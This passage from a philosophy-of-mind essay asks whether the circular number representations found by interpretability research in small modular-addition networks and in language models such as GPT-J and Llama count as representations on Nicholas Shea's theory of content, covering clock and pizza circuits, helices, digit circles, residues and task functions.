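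These answers form an approximate coset. At frequency 14 modulo 113, for example, a neuron might favour 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36. McCracken and colleagues describe a method that finds the one answer in the favoured sets at every frequency. They call it the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, after the exact theorem about remainders. Their template requires a few randomly chosen frequencies and, at each one, neurons that pick out sets containing the answer. It doesn't specify how the neurons do so. They compare the template to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a graph, which programmers can write with a linked list or a queue.

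The tests of the model used networks with one to four layers, including plain networks without attention and transformers with fixed or ordinary attention. The numbers entering the neurons were then replaced with fitted waves. Simple neurons described the first layer well in every design. In the plain networks, every layer could be described this way and the network still got every test sum right. In transformers with more than one layer, many neurons in later layers also needed a wave in *a* + *b*. When the modulus was 66, all the designs favoured frequencies that pick out exact cosets.

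This is good evidence that the neurons follow waves. He and colleagues also found a single frequency in each neuron of their network, though *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with just one neuron need not settle on a single frequency. But the step from waves to a shared algorithm adds little. An approximate coset can be any run of neighbours on the circle, however long, so a neuron that follows a single wave almost has to favour one. McCracken and colleagues attribute the shortness of their proof to the power of this definition. The template excludes a memorised table but could not have excluded either the clock or the pizza algorithm.

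### Discs and doughnuts

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, whose team overlaps with McCracken's, claim more specifically that networks with ordinary attention are not clocks. They plot the inputs to all first-layer neurons of one frequency for every pair of numbers modulo 59, which gives a cloud of 3,481 points. The shape of the cloud depends on the neurons' phases. Each simple neuron has one phase for *a* and one for *b*, which set where its two waves peak.

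If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the neurons respond only to the sum of the two embedded points, and the cloud is the flat disc of the pizza's midpoints. If the phases are independent, the cloud keeps the two angles separate and forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the disc and the torus are the only possibilities for simple neurons whose two phases follow the same distribution. An ideal clock would give a circle at this stage, with one point for each sum.

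They then measured the phases in hundreds of trained networks by finding the pair of numbers that excited each neuron most. If a neuron's two phases are equal, that pair has *a* = *b*. The pairs clustered near *a* = *b* in very similar patterns, whether the networks had fixed or ordinary attention. They also examined one circle in each of the clock and pizza networks published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, as expected for a disc. They also counted loops and hollows, because a disc has neither, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and a hollow. With either kind of attention, the first layer usually gave a disc, and the later layers moved towards a circle. Only plain networks that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus.

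Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock doesn't occur naturally, but their other results are not quite so clear. When they calculated Zhong's two measures for every possible triple, the two kinds of attention overlapped, and neither measure always separated them. They describe the two groups as very close under all metrics, yet the groups' gradient symmetricity differed by 0.775 on a standard measure of the distance between distributions, a gap their own table labels "very strong". They also found that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention contain an extra wave in *a* + *b*, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak multiplier. Nanda and colleagues had likewise found only two attention heads that multiply. So these networks may mostly use the pizza algorithm, with a little of the clock mixed in.

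An earlier version, *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, concludes that the two circuits are "equivalent representations". In the philosopher's sense of "representation", this doesn't follow from the shapes. A disc is a property of the vehicles, and identical vehicles can have different contents, as the dances of Shea's two groups of bees do. The further claim that both kinds of network add the two points together and respond to where the result lies does bear on content. If that is right, the two networks exploit the same relation, or nearly the same one, so they aren't a real example of different algorithms using one circle.

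Networks that receive their embeddings side by side are a better example. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained such networks to add modulo 31 and found a distance irrelevance of 0.976 to 0.990, at the clock's end of the scale. If the phases are independent and evenly spread, one can show that stretching a point changes the size of the scores but not which candidate ranks first. Like the clock, such a network is sensitive to the total angle. It has no attention to do the multiplying, but its neurons can multiply because applying their nonlinearity to a sum of two waves produces terms containing the waves' product.

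### How finely to count algorithms

Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. If we describe networks only by their answers, a clock, a pizza and a complete lookup table all count as the same. That description is enough to settle the content of single points on Millikan's theory, because each point for 5 has the same content in any network whose responses to it are right only when the number is 5.

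The template of McCracken and colleagues is one step finer. They relate it to David Marr's levels of analysis, which distinguish the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the machinery that carries out the procedure. They place their template at the first level, and their critics could still hold that the clock and the pizza differ at the second. So the dispute is partly about which level the word "algorithm" belongs to. Later papers still use both descriptions. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* calls the two mechanisms qualitatively different, while *The Discrete-Log Clock* lists them separately and then credits McCracken and colleagues with unifying them.

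Answering Shea's question about exploitation requires the second level. The template describes which answers the neurons favour, but not the relation between the two input points that explains why, so it can't show whether a network exploits a correspondence, or which one. At the second level, the total angle and the midpoint's line are different relations, even though both represent the same fact about two residues. If the exploited relation were part of the content, the contents would differ too. But then a traveller who switched from measuring distances on a map with a ruler to counting grid squares would change what the map represents, which seems wrong.

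Below that level, differences don't matter to content. Sager and colleagues found that changing the training method could spread the same computation over about 254 neurons in the first layer instead of about 154. The spread-out version survived the deletion of neurons better, while the compact one learned to subtract about twice as fast. The networks work differently, but both respond to the same relation between the same points. The hybrid that Zhong and colleagues suspected would be a harder case, since a single network would be exploiting the total angle on one circle and the midpoint on another. Its points would still stand for the same numbers on both circles, and the final scores would add up the results regardless of how each circle had produced them.

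## Whether the circles stand for numbers or only for residues

So far, "the point for 5" could mean the point for the number 5 or the point for every number that leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, such as 12 and 19. The difference hardly matters in a network trained to add modulo 7, but it does in a language model, which has to answer 37 + 85 with 122 rather than 22, even though both leave the same remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10 and 100.

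Both kinds of network use several circles, but for different reasons. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the modulus, 113, is prime, so each of the five circles gives every residue its own point. For example, the point for 20 on the frequency-14 circle is enough to identify the residue. The other four circles repeat this information, which increases the margin by which the correct answer outscores the others. In a language model, the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 each give only the number's remainder after division by that period.

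In the small network, residues are the more natural reading, because the network is trained to answer 37 to 100 + 50, which is correct for residues modulo 113 but not for ordinary numbers. One could still hold that the points stand for the whole numbers from 0 to 112 and that the network adds them, then subtracts 113 if necessary. The two descriptions agree on all 12,769 sums because each residue corresponds to exactly one number in that range. They would differ only if the network also had a token for, say, 133 and had to treat it like the token for 20.

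### Combining residues

Several residues together can determine a number that none of them determines alone. By the Chinese remainder theorem, if no two of the moduli share a factor greater than 1, each combination of residues belongs to exactly one number in a range whose length is the product of the moduli. For example, the residues mod 2 and mod 5 together determine any number from 0 to 9.

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
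|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Modulo 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

No two columns match, so the only odd digit that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 is 7. Addition also works row by row. For 7 + 5, the top row gives 1 + 1, which is 0 modulo 2, and the bottom row gives 2 + 0, which is 2. Only the column for 2 has a 0 above a 2, and 2 is the last digit of 12.

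Fu and colleagues use the theorem to interpret their experiments with different number bases. Adding a column of digits splits into sums modulo 2 and modulo 5 in base ten, and into sums modulo 3 and modulo 5 in base fifteen. Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so no two of its factors satisfy the theorem, and in base sixteen the networks developed no readable residues.

The periods in the helix formula, however, are poorly suited to the theorem. Periods 2 and 5 together determine the last digit, so period 10 adds nothing new. Period 100 determines the last two digits, which in turn determine the residues for the other three periods, so all four circles together distinguish only 100 numbers. Circles of periods 7, 11 and 13 would distinguish 1,001, but language models don't seem to have them. In the transformer that Fu and colleagues trained on ordinary text, probes for residues modulo 3, 7 and 9 did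 little better than guessing, while the probe for residues modulo 4, which shares a factor with 10, scored 34.9 out of 100.

### 37 + 85

The table gives the angles for both numbers, for their sum, and for 22. The last column gives the angles on a circle of period 200, which the helix formula does not include.

| Number | Line | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Period 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
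| 37 | 37 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 133.2° | 66.6° |
| 85 | 85 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 306° | 153° |
| 122 | 122 | 0° | 144° | 72° | 79.2° | 219.6° |
| 22 | 22 | 0° | 144° | 72° | 79.2° | 39.6° |

On the circle of period 2, two half turns make a full turn, so the answer is even. On the circle of period 5, the angles add up to 144 degrees, so the answer has remainder 2 when divided by 5. Together, these results mean the last digit is 2. The circle of period 10 gives the same digit. On the circle of period 100, the angles add up to 439.2 degrees, which is 79.2 degrees past a full turn, the position of 22. Among the possible answers from 0 to 198, only 22 and 122 have that position.

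The missing hundred is the full turn that drops out on the last of these circles. The two input points, at 133.2 and 306 degrees, each identify a single number below 100, so a later layer with access to both could work out that the numbers add up to more than 100. But a network that only adds the angles loses the hundred and has to get it from the line or from a circle with a longer period.

In Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching test, the circles without the line scored 6.83, and the full helix scored 7.21. The test patched input numbers from 0 to 99, which the circle of period 100 already distinguishes, so the small difference gives little information about whether the line matters for the sum. The longest period in their fitted helix for *a* + *b* is also 100, so only the line can separate 122 from 22.

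Adding along a fitted line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, but the line could still be the source of the hundreds digit. The test counted a sum as correct only if the result was closer to the position of the right answer than to any other. The line is evidently too imprecise to separate 122 from 123. Separating 122 from 22 is much easier, because a result that is off by 40 would still be closer to the right number.

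But when Kantamneni and Tegmark included numbers up to 360, GPT-J's activations jumped sharply at 100 along the direction in which they vary most. Three-digit numbers seem to lie in a different region, so the line for 0 to 99 doesn't simply continue to 122, at least on the input tokens.

The other possibility is a longer circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark calculated how each of the neurons that most directly influence GPT-J's answer raises or lowers the logits of the numbers from 0 to 198. Many of these patterns had a period of about 200, and they suggest that the neurons separate answers below 100 from those above it. On a circle with that period, 22 and 122 are opposite each other. However, a wave of period 200 is about the slowest that fits into a range of 199 answers, and a gradual rise or fall over the whole range would produce much the same result. The patterns therefore show that these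 neurons carry information about size, but not whether that information comes from a line or a circle.

For sums up to 198, the distinction hardly matters, because each sum has its own residue modulo 200. A line and a circle of period 200 would give different answers only for larger sums, such as 150 + 80, where the line gives 230 and the circle gives 30. Training data can leave the same question open. Fu and colleagues used single-token sums that never exceed 999, and they point out that the data would be identical if the task were addition modulo 1000 or 1111. Their sums of longer numbers did not have this ambiguity, because the last token of each answer had to be a sum modulo 1000.

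### A rough size and an exact residue

The division is similar in GPT-2-XL, where Zhou and colleagues traced the rough size of an answer to slow waves and the exact number to fast ones. The slowest wave in the final logits has period 520, the whole range of numbers the model can write as one token. For 15 + 93, this wave raises the logits of numbers around 108, though its peak doesn't fall exactly on 108. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's provisional answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. When they trained the same network from random weights, it developed no fast waves. It still got 94.44% of new sums right, and its wrong answers were often off by one, as one would expect from a network that represents only approximate size.

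Feucht and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B show the opposite limitation. The state that Llama computes for "six months after August" is not a residue modulo 12. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but when the researchers pasted the two states into ordinary sums, the model gave a different number for each. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, the pasted state produced the correct sum 63% of the time. For example, it produced 30 for twenty months after October. So the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the result into a month.

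But the pasted state doesn't determine the hundreds digit, since the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't need the hundreds digit in questions about months, where the sums are always small. They also pasted in only some of the directions in the activation, so the hundred may have come from the sum they pasted into. On either explanation, the shared state determines only the last two digits.

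Researchers could also control the sum by setting the circles directly. They trained probes to find the circles in ordinary addition, then used the probes to turn the circles in a question about months. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 (July), and turning the circles to the positions for 6 should make the model answer June. This usually worked, although the circles had to be ten times their normal size. This shows that later layers respond to the circles jointly as a sum, since the circles of period 2 and 5 alone could not single out a month.

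This suggests a way to assign content in language models. A latitude alone doesn't specify a place on Earth, and neither does a longitude, but together they do. Similarly, the point on the circle of period 10 represents only that a number ends in 2, while all the circles together with something that tracks size can represent 122. The consumer of the whole arrangement is the late layers taken together, because the scores from all the periods add up, and 122 is the answer because it has the highest total. This also answers the objection that a late neuron may respond to only one period, so no single part of the model uses the circles together.

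### Digits, a line or a helix

Researchers also disagree about what the whole arrangement in a language model encodes. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) summarizes earlier proposals that numbers lie on circles, on a line or on a helix. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that a model stores each digit on its own circle of ten positions, so that 37 is a 3 on one circle and a 7 on another. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, argue that it stores the size of the number along a line. The proposals lead to different predictions about the model's mistakes and the effects of interventions.

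| Reading | What the model stores for 37 | Likely wrong answers to 37 + 85 | Effect of an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | A 3 and a 7 | One wrong digit, such as 132 or 222 | Changing the tens digit of 375 gives 325 |
| Line | A position a little over a third of the way to 100 | Near misses, such as 121 or 124 | Pushing along the line gives a larger answer |
| Helix | A position on a line and on several circles | A slip on one component, such as 112 or 22 | Replacing the whole helix changes the number |

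The mistakes language models make in arithmetic suggest that they represent numbers digit by digit rather than as positions on a line. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, such models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. Comparisons of size also suggest this. When two numbers differed in one digit, Llama 3 8B chose the larger 94% of the time if the units differed and 92% of the time if the hundreds did. If it compared positions on a line, pairs that differ by hundreds should have been far easier.

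They then trained a circular probe for each digit, using the numbers up to 2,000. In base ten, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases they succeeded less than 20% of the time, and a single circular probe for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time. Digit circles are unsurprising in Mistral, whose tokenizer splits numbers into digits, but more surprising in Llama 3 8B, which has one token for each number up to 999.

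Researchers tested whether Llama uses the circles by rotating one digit's circle by half a turn, which should add 5 to the digit, and asking the model to add 0 to the number. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and about half of its answers were close. A similar intervention along a line produced the intended answer less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore have some effect, but the model probably has other sources of information about the number, since so few answers were exactly as intended.

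But these results don't distinguish a representation of digits from a helix. A circle for the tens digit would put all the numbers from 30 to 39 at 108 degrees, while a circle of period 100 spreads them from 108 to 140.4 degrees. If a probe rotates the second circle back by 16.2 degrees, these numbers lie between 91.8 and 124.2 degrees, all closer to 108 than to the angles for a tens digit of 2 or 4. The probe would then read the tens digit perfectly from a network that has no circle for it. Rotating by half a turn doesn't distinguish the two circles either. On a circle of period 100 it adds 50, which turns 75 into 25, just as adding 5 to the tens digit does.

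The two readings differ where a digit rolls over. On a circle of period 100, 39 and 40 are 3.6 degrees apart, but on a circle for the tens digit they are 36 degrees apart. When Kantamneni and Tegmark checked numbers ending in 3 in GPT-J, 93 fell between 89 and 95, whereas on a tens circle 93 and 95 would share a point. The readings also differ on carrying. With digit circles, the tens in 37 + 85 add up to 108 + 288 degrees, which is the position of 1 after a full turn. The model then has to add a carry from the units to reach the correct 2. The circle of period 100 gives the right position without a carry. Errors of 10 in GPT-J didn't come from forgotten carries, so the helix seems the better description of that model.

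Mistakes near a rollover could also help tell the two readings apart. For 37 + 55 = 92, a slip of one place on the tens circle, from 9 to 0, would give 2, which is off by 90. A slip of a tenth of a turn on a helix would give 102, which is off by 10. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too small and 27.9% were exactly 10 too large, but both readings allow such errors in most sums.

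The evidence for a line comes mainly from probes. Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the activations of LLaMA-2 and Mistral models to predict the logarithms of numbers with two to ten digits. The predictions correlated closely with the true values from the first layer on, but at every layer fewer than half were within 1% of the number. Pushing Mistral-7B's activations along the probe's direction in six middle layers raised its answer 73% of the time. This test was loose because any larger answer counted as a success. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 went from 6455 to 12515.

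One of Zhu and colleagues' own experiments fits better with the circles standing for digits than for whole numbers. Mistral reads 5678 one digit at a time, and by the 6 its activations already encode the partial number 56. When they replaced the activation at the 6 with the one from the second 9 of 9999, the model added as if the number were 5978. Only the digit at that place changed, although a probe could read the partial number 99 from the pasted activation.

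More recent work suggests that models hold both kinds of information. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) measures how differently a model represents each pair of numbers. Differences in the logarithm of their size account for 55% to 63% of the variation, and differences in digit count account for 8% to 15%. The second measure ignores which digits the numbers contain, so this result doesn't refute Levy and Geva. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) finds that one probe can read a number's logarithm almost perfectly from Mistral-7B whether the number is in decimal or scientific notation, which is hard to explain if the model stored only the written digits. On numbers in real scientific papers, though, the probe accounted for only about half of the variation.

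A logarithmic line is also poorly suited to addition, because adding two positions on it gives the position of the product, as on a slide rule. It could supply a rough size for a sum only if some later part of the network converted the positions to a linear scale before adding them. The helix for 0 to 99 uses a linear scale, so the two findings may concern different things, or the same curve over different ranges.

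People who design number encodings by hand tend to combine residues with size. The encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) gives each number a set of circles whose periods are powers of ten, from a thousandth to a trillion, and adds a term for the logarithm of its size. The longest circle could in principle distinguish all whole numbers below a trillion, but neighbouring numbers would be almost at the same point on it. In language models too, the two readings are less opposed than they sound. Size along a line is too imprecise for exact sums, and residues for periods up to 100 are ambiguous for sums above 99, so a model that adds correctly needs something like both.

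### 112 ways to name the points

Even if we know that a network adds modulo a prime on a circle whose points stand for residues, we can't tell from the circle which point stands for which residue. If we relabel every residue by multiplying it by the same nonzero number, all the sums remain true, as they did when we tripled every number. Because the modulus is prime, no two residues get the same label.

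The table shows all the ways of naming the seven points of a circle with modulus 7 so that adding angles matches adding residues.

| Steps around the circle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Steps 5 and 4 lead to step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 + 4 = 2 |
| Multiplied by 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Multiplied by 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
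| Multiplied by 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 + 2 = 1 |
| Multiplied by 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 + 6 = 3 |
| Multiplied by 6 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

Every equation in the last column is correct modulo 7, and no other namings work. The point at step 0 has to stand for 0, because adding it leaves every other point where it is. Step 1 can stand for anything except 0, and that choice determines the rest, because adding step 1 repeatedly reaches every other point. So there are six namings for modulus 7 and 112 for modulus 113.

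These 112 namings are the frequencies from 1 to 112, since a circle that makes *k* turns has the same points as a circle that makes one, with the numbers in a different order. To compare neurons, McCracken and colleagues renumber the inputs so that every neuron goes around its circle once. After that, neurons from a clock, a pizza and a plain network that add modulo 59 look alike. They don't draw any conclusion about content, but the renumbering shows that a circle considered alone has no particular frequency. Using five circles doesn't fix the frequencies either, because multiplying every residue by 3 changes all five together and leaves the sums on each circle intact.

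Shea's conditions therefore can't determine a single naming from the structure alone. The relation between the points at steps 5 and 4 could correspond to adding up to 2, 4 or any other residue except 0, and in each case the rest of the correspondence fits perfectly.

### Whether the tokens settle the matter

The embedding table and the final matrix fix which point goes with which token. This doesn't settle what the points stand for, because a token is only a label and we still have to explain why the token 5 stands for 5.

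The small network's training sums don't settle that. Its complete addition table consists of triples such as 5, 4, 2. Multiplying every entry by 3, modulo 7, turns that triple into 1, 5, 6, which is also in the table, and leaves the table as a whole unchanged. So nothing in the sums distinguishes the token 1 from the token 3. The realist's argument against Egan, that the training sums determine which number each token stands for, was too strong. The sums exclude 5,034 of the 5,040 possible pairings of tokens with numbers, but six remain. A researcher who tripled the number assigned to every input and output token would still predict the network's answers correctly, including its mistakes.

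One response is to accept that the points represent only places in a cycle of 113, with one place marked as zero. The 5 in "the point for 5" would then come from the researchers who wrote the training data. Another response is to train the network to multiply modulo 113 as well. Only the token 1 would then leave every other token unchanged in multiplication, so all but one of the namings would fail.

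Language models do ordinary addition, which constrains what their tokens can stand for more than addition modulo 100 does. Multiplying each number by 3 and keeping the last two digits turns 1 + 33 = 34 into 3 + 99 = 2, which is true modulo 100 but false for ordinary numbers. Ordinary sums don't wrap around, so only one way of assigning the numbers 0 to 99 to the tokens makes them all true. If a model's states held only the circles up to period 100, 40 assignments would remain possible, one for each multiplier below 100 that shares no factor with 100. Any feature that distinguishes 122 from 22, such as a line or a longer circle, rules out the other 39 once the model's sums have to be consistent with it.

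Numbers also appear in ordinary text outside addition, as in seven days in a week or sixty minutes in an hour, and such associations affect how the circles form. When Fu and colleagues swapped the numbers between passages of training text, their probe for the last digit did much worse. So the tokens do more to settle what the circles stand for in a language model than in the small network, where researchers understand the circles best.

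## Whether training gives the network the task of adding

A correspondence between angles and numbers can explain a network's success only if the network has a task to succeed at. We count 52 as the right answer to 37 + 15, but we could also judge that output by how often people write it after that question, or by whether it pleased a user. Shea's theory requires a standard of success that doesn't depend on who is judging, and bases it on the system's own behaviour and history.

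### Task functions

Shea requires a task function to be robust and to have been either stabilized by evolution, learning or survival or deliberately designed. An outcome is robust if the system reaches it from a range of inputs and in a range of relevant circumstances. A squirrel raiding a bird feeder gets the nuts even if the wind knocks it off balance or someone has fitted a collar to the pole. A ball that kept shaking itself would also reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but Shea doesn't count that outcome as robust because the ball would shake in the same way wherever it was.

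A process stabilizes an outcome if the system is disposed to produce that outcome now partly because it produced it in the past. The outcome must contribute directly to this disposition. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help establish the habit, but only getting the grape does so directly.

To show why history matters, Shea imagines a small machine whose parts were thrown together by an earthquake. It runs along a workbench and always stops at the same point. If a random fault then makes it stop somewhere else, nothing settles whether it has failed or has started to succeed at something new. But if there is a power source at the original stopping point and the machine has recharged there a few times, reaching that point is part of why it still runs. Stopping elsewhere is then a failure, and a false inner state could explain it. Before the machine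 had this history, there was no success or failure for content to explain, so on Shea's theory its states had no content.

The philosopher Robert Rupert, who reviewed Shea's book in *Content without Function* (2021), thinks that Shea gives success too large a role. For Rupert, cognitive science explains why behaviour departs from what a null hypothesis predicts. For example, people who have read a page give answers that correlate with its text, and a scientist can model how this happens without considering which answers are wrong. Some behaviour is neither a success nor a failure, as when someone who has seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it becomes more likely to write "lamp" in a list of furniture. Rupert also doubts that brains compute many functions, other than very narrow ones, precisely enough to have definite right and wrong outputs.

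Shea replies that Rupert is answering a wider question, about which behaviour cognitive science should explain. Shea is asking which behaviour counts as the kind of success that correct representation can explain. Calling behaviour successful in this sense doesn't mean approving of it, since correct representations can help someone to catch a falling child or to stab a person in the heart. Shea attributes priming to properties of the vehicles, not to their content.

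Networks that add give some support to both of them. GPT-J's wrong answers are off by 10 far more often than chance would predict. Researchers study this pattern the same way they study the right answers, as Rupert would expect. But his worry about imprecise functions hardly applies to a network that adds modulo 113, because its function is narrow and definite.

### What the small network's training stabilizes

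The small network gives different answers to different sums, so the outcome it produces robustly has to be something like "the token for the sum modulo 113". The trained network produces this outcome for almost all of its 12,769 different possible inputs. It is harder to say what would count as a range of circumstances, because the network isn't exposed to changing outside conditions such as wind. Success on pairs that training left out is the nearest equivalent, though strictly those are just more inputs. Shea allows robustness to come in degrees and expects content to explain less where there is little robustness.

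Training is the stabilizing process. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which falls when the network gives the listed answer a higher probability. This differs a little from how a rat learns to repeat what has brought it food, because training pushes the network towards the listed answer whatever the network has just produced. Shea's definition can accommodate this, because he also counts learning from outcomes that come close to the target and from the bad results of missing it.

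Every output that training favoured was both the sum of its pair and the token the training list gave for that pair. These two descriptions differ only for pairs not on the list. Shea's treatment of frogs suggests how to choose between them. A frog snaps at small dark things that fly past, but the habit persists because those things have mostly been flies, so catching flies is the function. Similarly, each token was on the list because it was the sum, so giving the sum seems the better description of the network's task.

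A network that has only memorized its training pairs has had the same kind of training, on the same list, as one that has learned to add. Its right answers to some 3,800 different inputs are a robust outcome of a sort, but it doesn't robustly give the sum for pairs in general. Shea requires a task function to be both robust and stabilized, so by this test the memorizing network has only the narrower function of answering the pairs on its list. Once it has learned the clock, it has the wider function of adding, although the training signal hasn't changed. One could object that its function was always to add and that it was bad at it at first. Shea does say that a system can have a function it is no longer able to perform, but he is describing a lost ability, not one that has yet to develop.

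If a network memorized all 12,769 answers, it would have the same task function as the clock. On Shea's account, the history of stabilization explains why a system produces an outcome, and its inner workings explain how. A clock and a complete table differ in how they produce the answers.

Researchers also wrote the list to get a network that adds, which looks like design. Shea doesn't use design to explain where content comes from, because a design depends on what the designer already has in mind. He reports a related objection from Egan, who argues that the book contains a pragmatic element that Shea doesn't recognise. In an adding network, the most obvious candidate is the researchers' choice of answers. But the same list could have come from a record of a cogwheel with 113 teeth, turned by one number of teeth and then by another. The network would have learned from that record in the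 same way, even if nobody had thought of it as addition.

### Why this training produces circles

The loss depends only on the probability of the right token, and a memorized table can make that probability as high as a clock can. Edelman and colleagues explain the preference for circles by the size of the weights. For each pair of inputs, they subtract the score of the best wrong answer from the score of the right one. The smallest of these differences, for weights of a fixed total size, is the network's margin. According to an earlier theorem they rely on, training with a slight penalty on large weights tends towards the largest possible margin.

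One theorem covers plain networks whose neurons square their input and that are trained on every pair. If such a network adds modulo a prime *p*, has at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons and reaches the largest possible margin, then each neuron's weights must be cosine waves of a single frequency. The phases of a neuron's two input waves add up to the phase of its output wave, and every possible frequency occurs in some neuron. For modulus 113, the theorem requires at least 448 neurons. In networks that added modulo 23 and modulo 71, the measured margin approached the predicted value during training. The same design can also hold a memorized solution, so circles are not the only solution it allows.

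A calculation with the clock's scores for modulus 7 suggests why every frequency is useful. The last column gives the right answer's lead divided by the number of circles, assuming each circle uses the same amount of weight.

| Turns around the circle | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Lead per circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.50 | 1.17 |

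With all three circles, every wrong answer scores −0.50, so none scores closer to the right answer than the others. Nanda and colleagues' network uses only five of its 56 possible frequencies, so the theorem doesn't describe it exactly. The network also has attention and a different kind of neuron, and it was trained on fewer than half of the pairs.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the result to sums of more than two numbers. For *k* numbers, a network with at least 2²ᵏ⁻²(*p* − 1) neurons can reach the largest margin, and each neuron again uses a single frequency. For two numbers, this is the same 4(*p* − 1) as before. For three numbers and modulus *p* = 113, it is 1,792 neurons, and each further number multiplies this by four.

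These theorems describe where training should end up. He and colleagues also analysed how their network, which adds modulo 23, gets there. Each of its 512 neurons starts with small random weights, which contain a little of all 11 possible frequencies. For a neuron to support the right answer at a given frequency, the phase of its output wave must be twice the phase of its input wave. A frequency that starts out strong and close to meeting this condition grows faster than the others, and its growth speeds up as it gets larger, until it dominates the neuron. He and colleagues call this a lottery, because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins in each neuron.

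That network trained on all 529 pairs with no penalty on its weights. Circles can therefore form even when there are no unseen pairs to get right and no explicit pressure to keep the weights small. He and colleagues also trained a network on three quarters of the pairs with a strong penalty. It memorized its pairs before it generalized, as Nanda and colleagues' transformer had done, but it memorized them using rough waves, and the penalty later removed the surplus frequencies. The network was thus already using something like the later method while it memorized, so a network in that stage may be less like a lookup table than its poor results on new pairs suggest.

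### Ordinary addition

The theorems rely on a symmetry that ordinary addition lacks. In addition modulo 113, no number comes first or last, and adding 1 to either input always moves the answer one place around the cycle. Cosine waves suit this arrangement because shifting one changes only its phase. The numbers from 0 to 99, by contrast, have a smallest and a largest, and some of their sums exceed 99.

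A network can therefore add them with no circles at all. Suppose that the embedding places each number along a line at a distance equal to its size, and attention adds the two distances to get *s*. The network can then give each candidate answer *c* the score

2*sc* − *c*² = *s*² − (*s* − *c*)²,

which is highest when *c* equals *s*. The left-hand side needs only fixed weights for each candidate, so the network never has to multiply one input by the other. For 37 + 15, the candidate 52 scores 2,704, while 51 and 53 both score 2,703. The right answer wins, but by very little on a scale that runs down to −18,612 for the candidate 198. A small error in the weights would produce answers that are off by one, like many of the mistakes GPT-2-XL made when Zhou and colleagues trained it from random weights.

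Modulo 113, the same method would fail for the 6,328 pairs whose sum is 113 or more, unless the network subtracted 113 from those sums. A network that adds on a line would also exploit a structural correspondence, but a different one from the clock's, between lengths and sizes. Edelman and colleagues note that transformers trained on standard arithmetic don't, by default, learn a method that works outside the range of their training data.

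### Whether a feature's origin fixes its content

The margin argument and the lottery explain how the vehicles formed, but not what the points on a circle represent. The margin argument uses only the pattern of the addition table, which stays the same when every number is tripled. It therefore leads to the same waves under each of the 112 ways of naming the points. The lottery explains why one neuron has frequency 3 and another frequency 8, but a different draw would have given a network that adds just as well.

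For Shea, the relevant part of a network's history is which outputs training stabilized. Suppose someone filled a network with random weights that happened to match those of a trained clock. It would give the right answers, but it would have no task function. Unlike the machine on the workbench, it couldn't acquire one through use, since its weights wouldn't change and its answers wouldn't help keep it running. By contrast, the network Gromov constructed from formulas gets its task function from its design.

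This result is strange because researchers could take the accidental network apart and explain its answers just as they explain a trained network's. Rosa Cao makes a similar complaint about historical theories in general, namely that scientists freely attribute representations without mentioning evolutionary history. Cao proposes that function depends on the forces currently acting on a system instead of on past selection. During training, the loss would be such a force, since it would push the weights back if they drifted. But nothing acts on the weights after training, so it isn't clear that this proposal would give a finished network a function either. Shea considers basing stabilization on present forces but rejects the idea because a system doesn't exercise its dispositions continuously.

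### Language models

A language model's first and longest training aims instead at predicting the next token. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next. GPT-J and Pythia had only this pretraining. Many later models also learn from human feedback. People say which of two answers they prefer, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings then guide further training.

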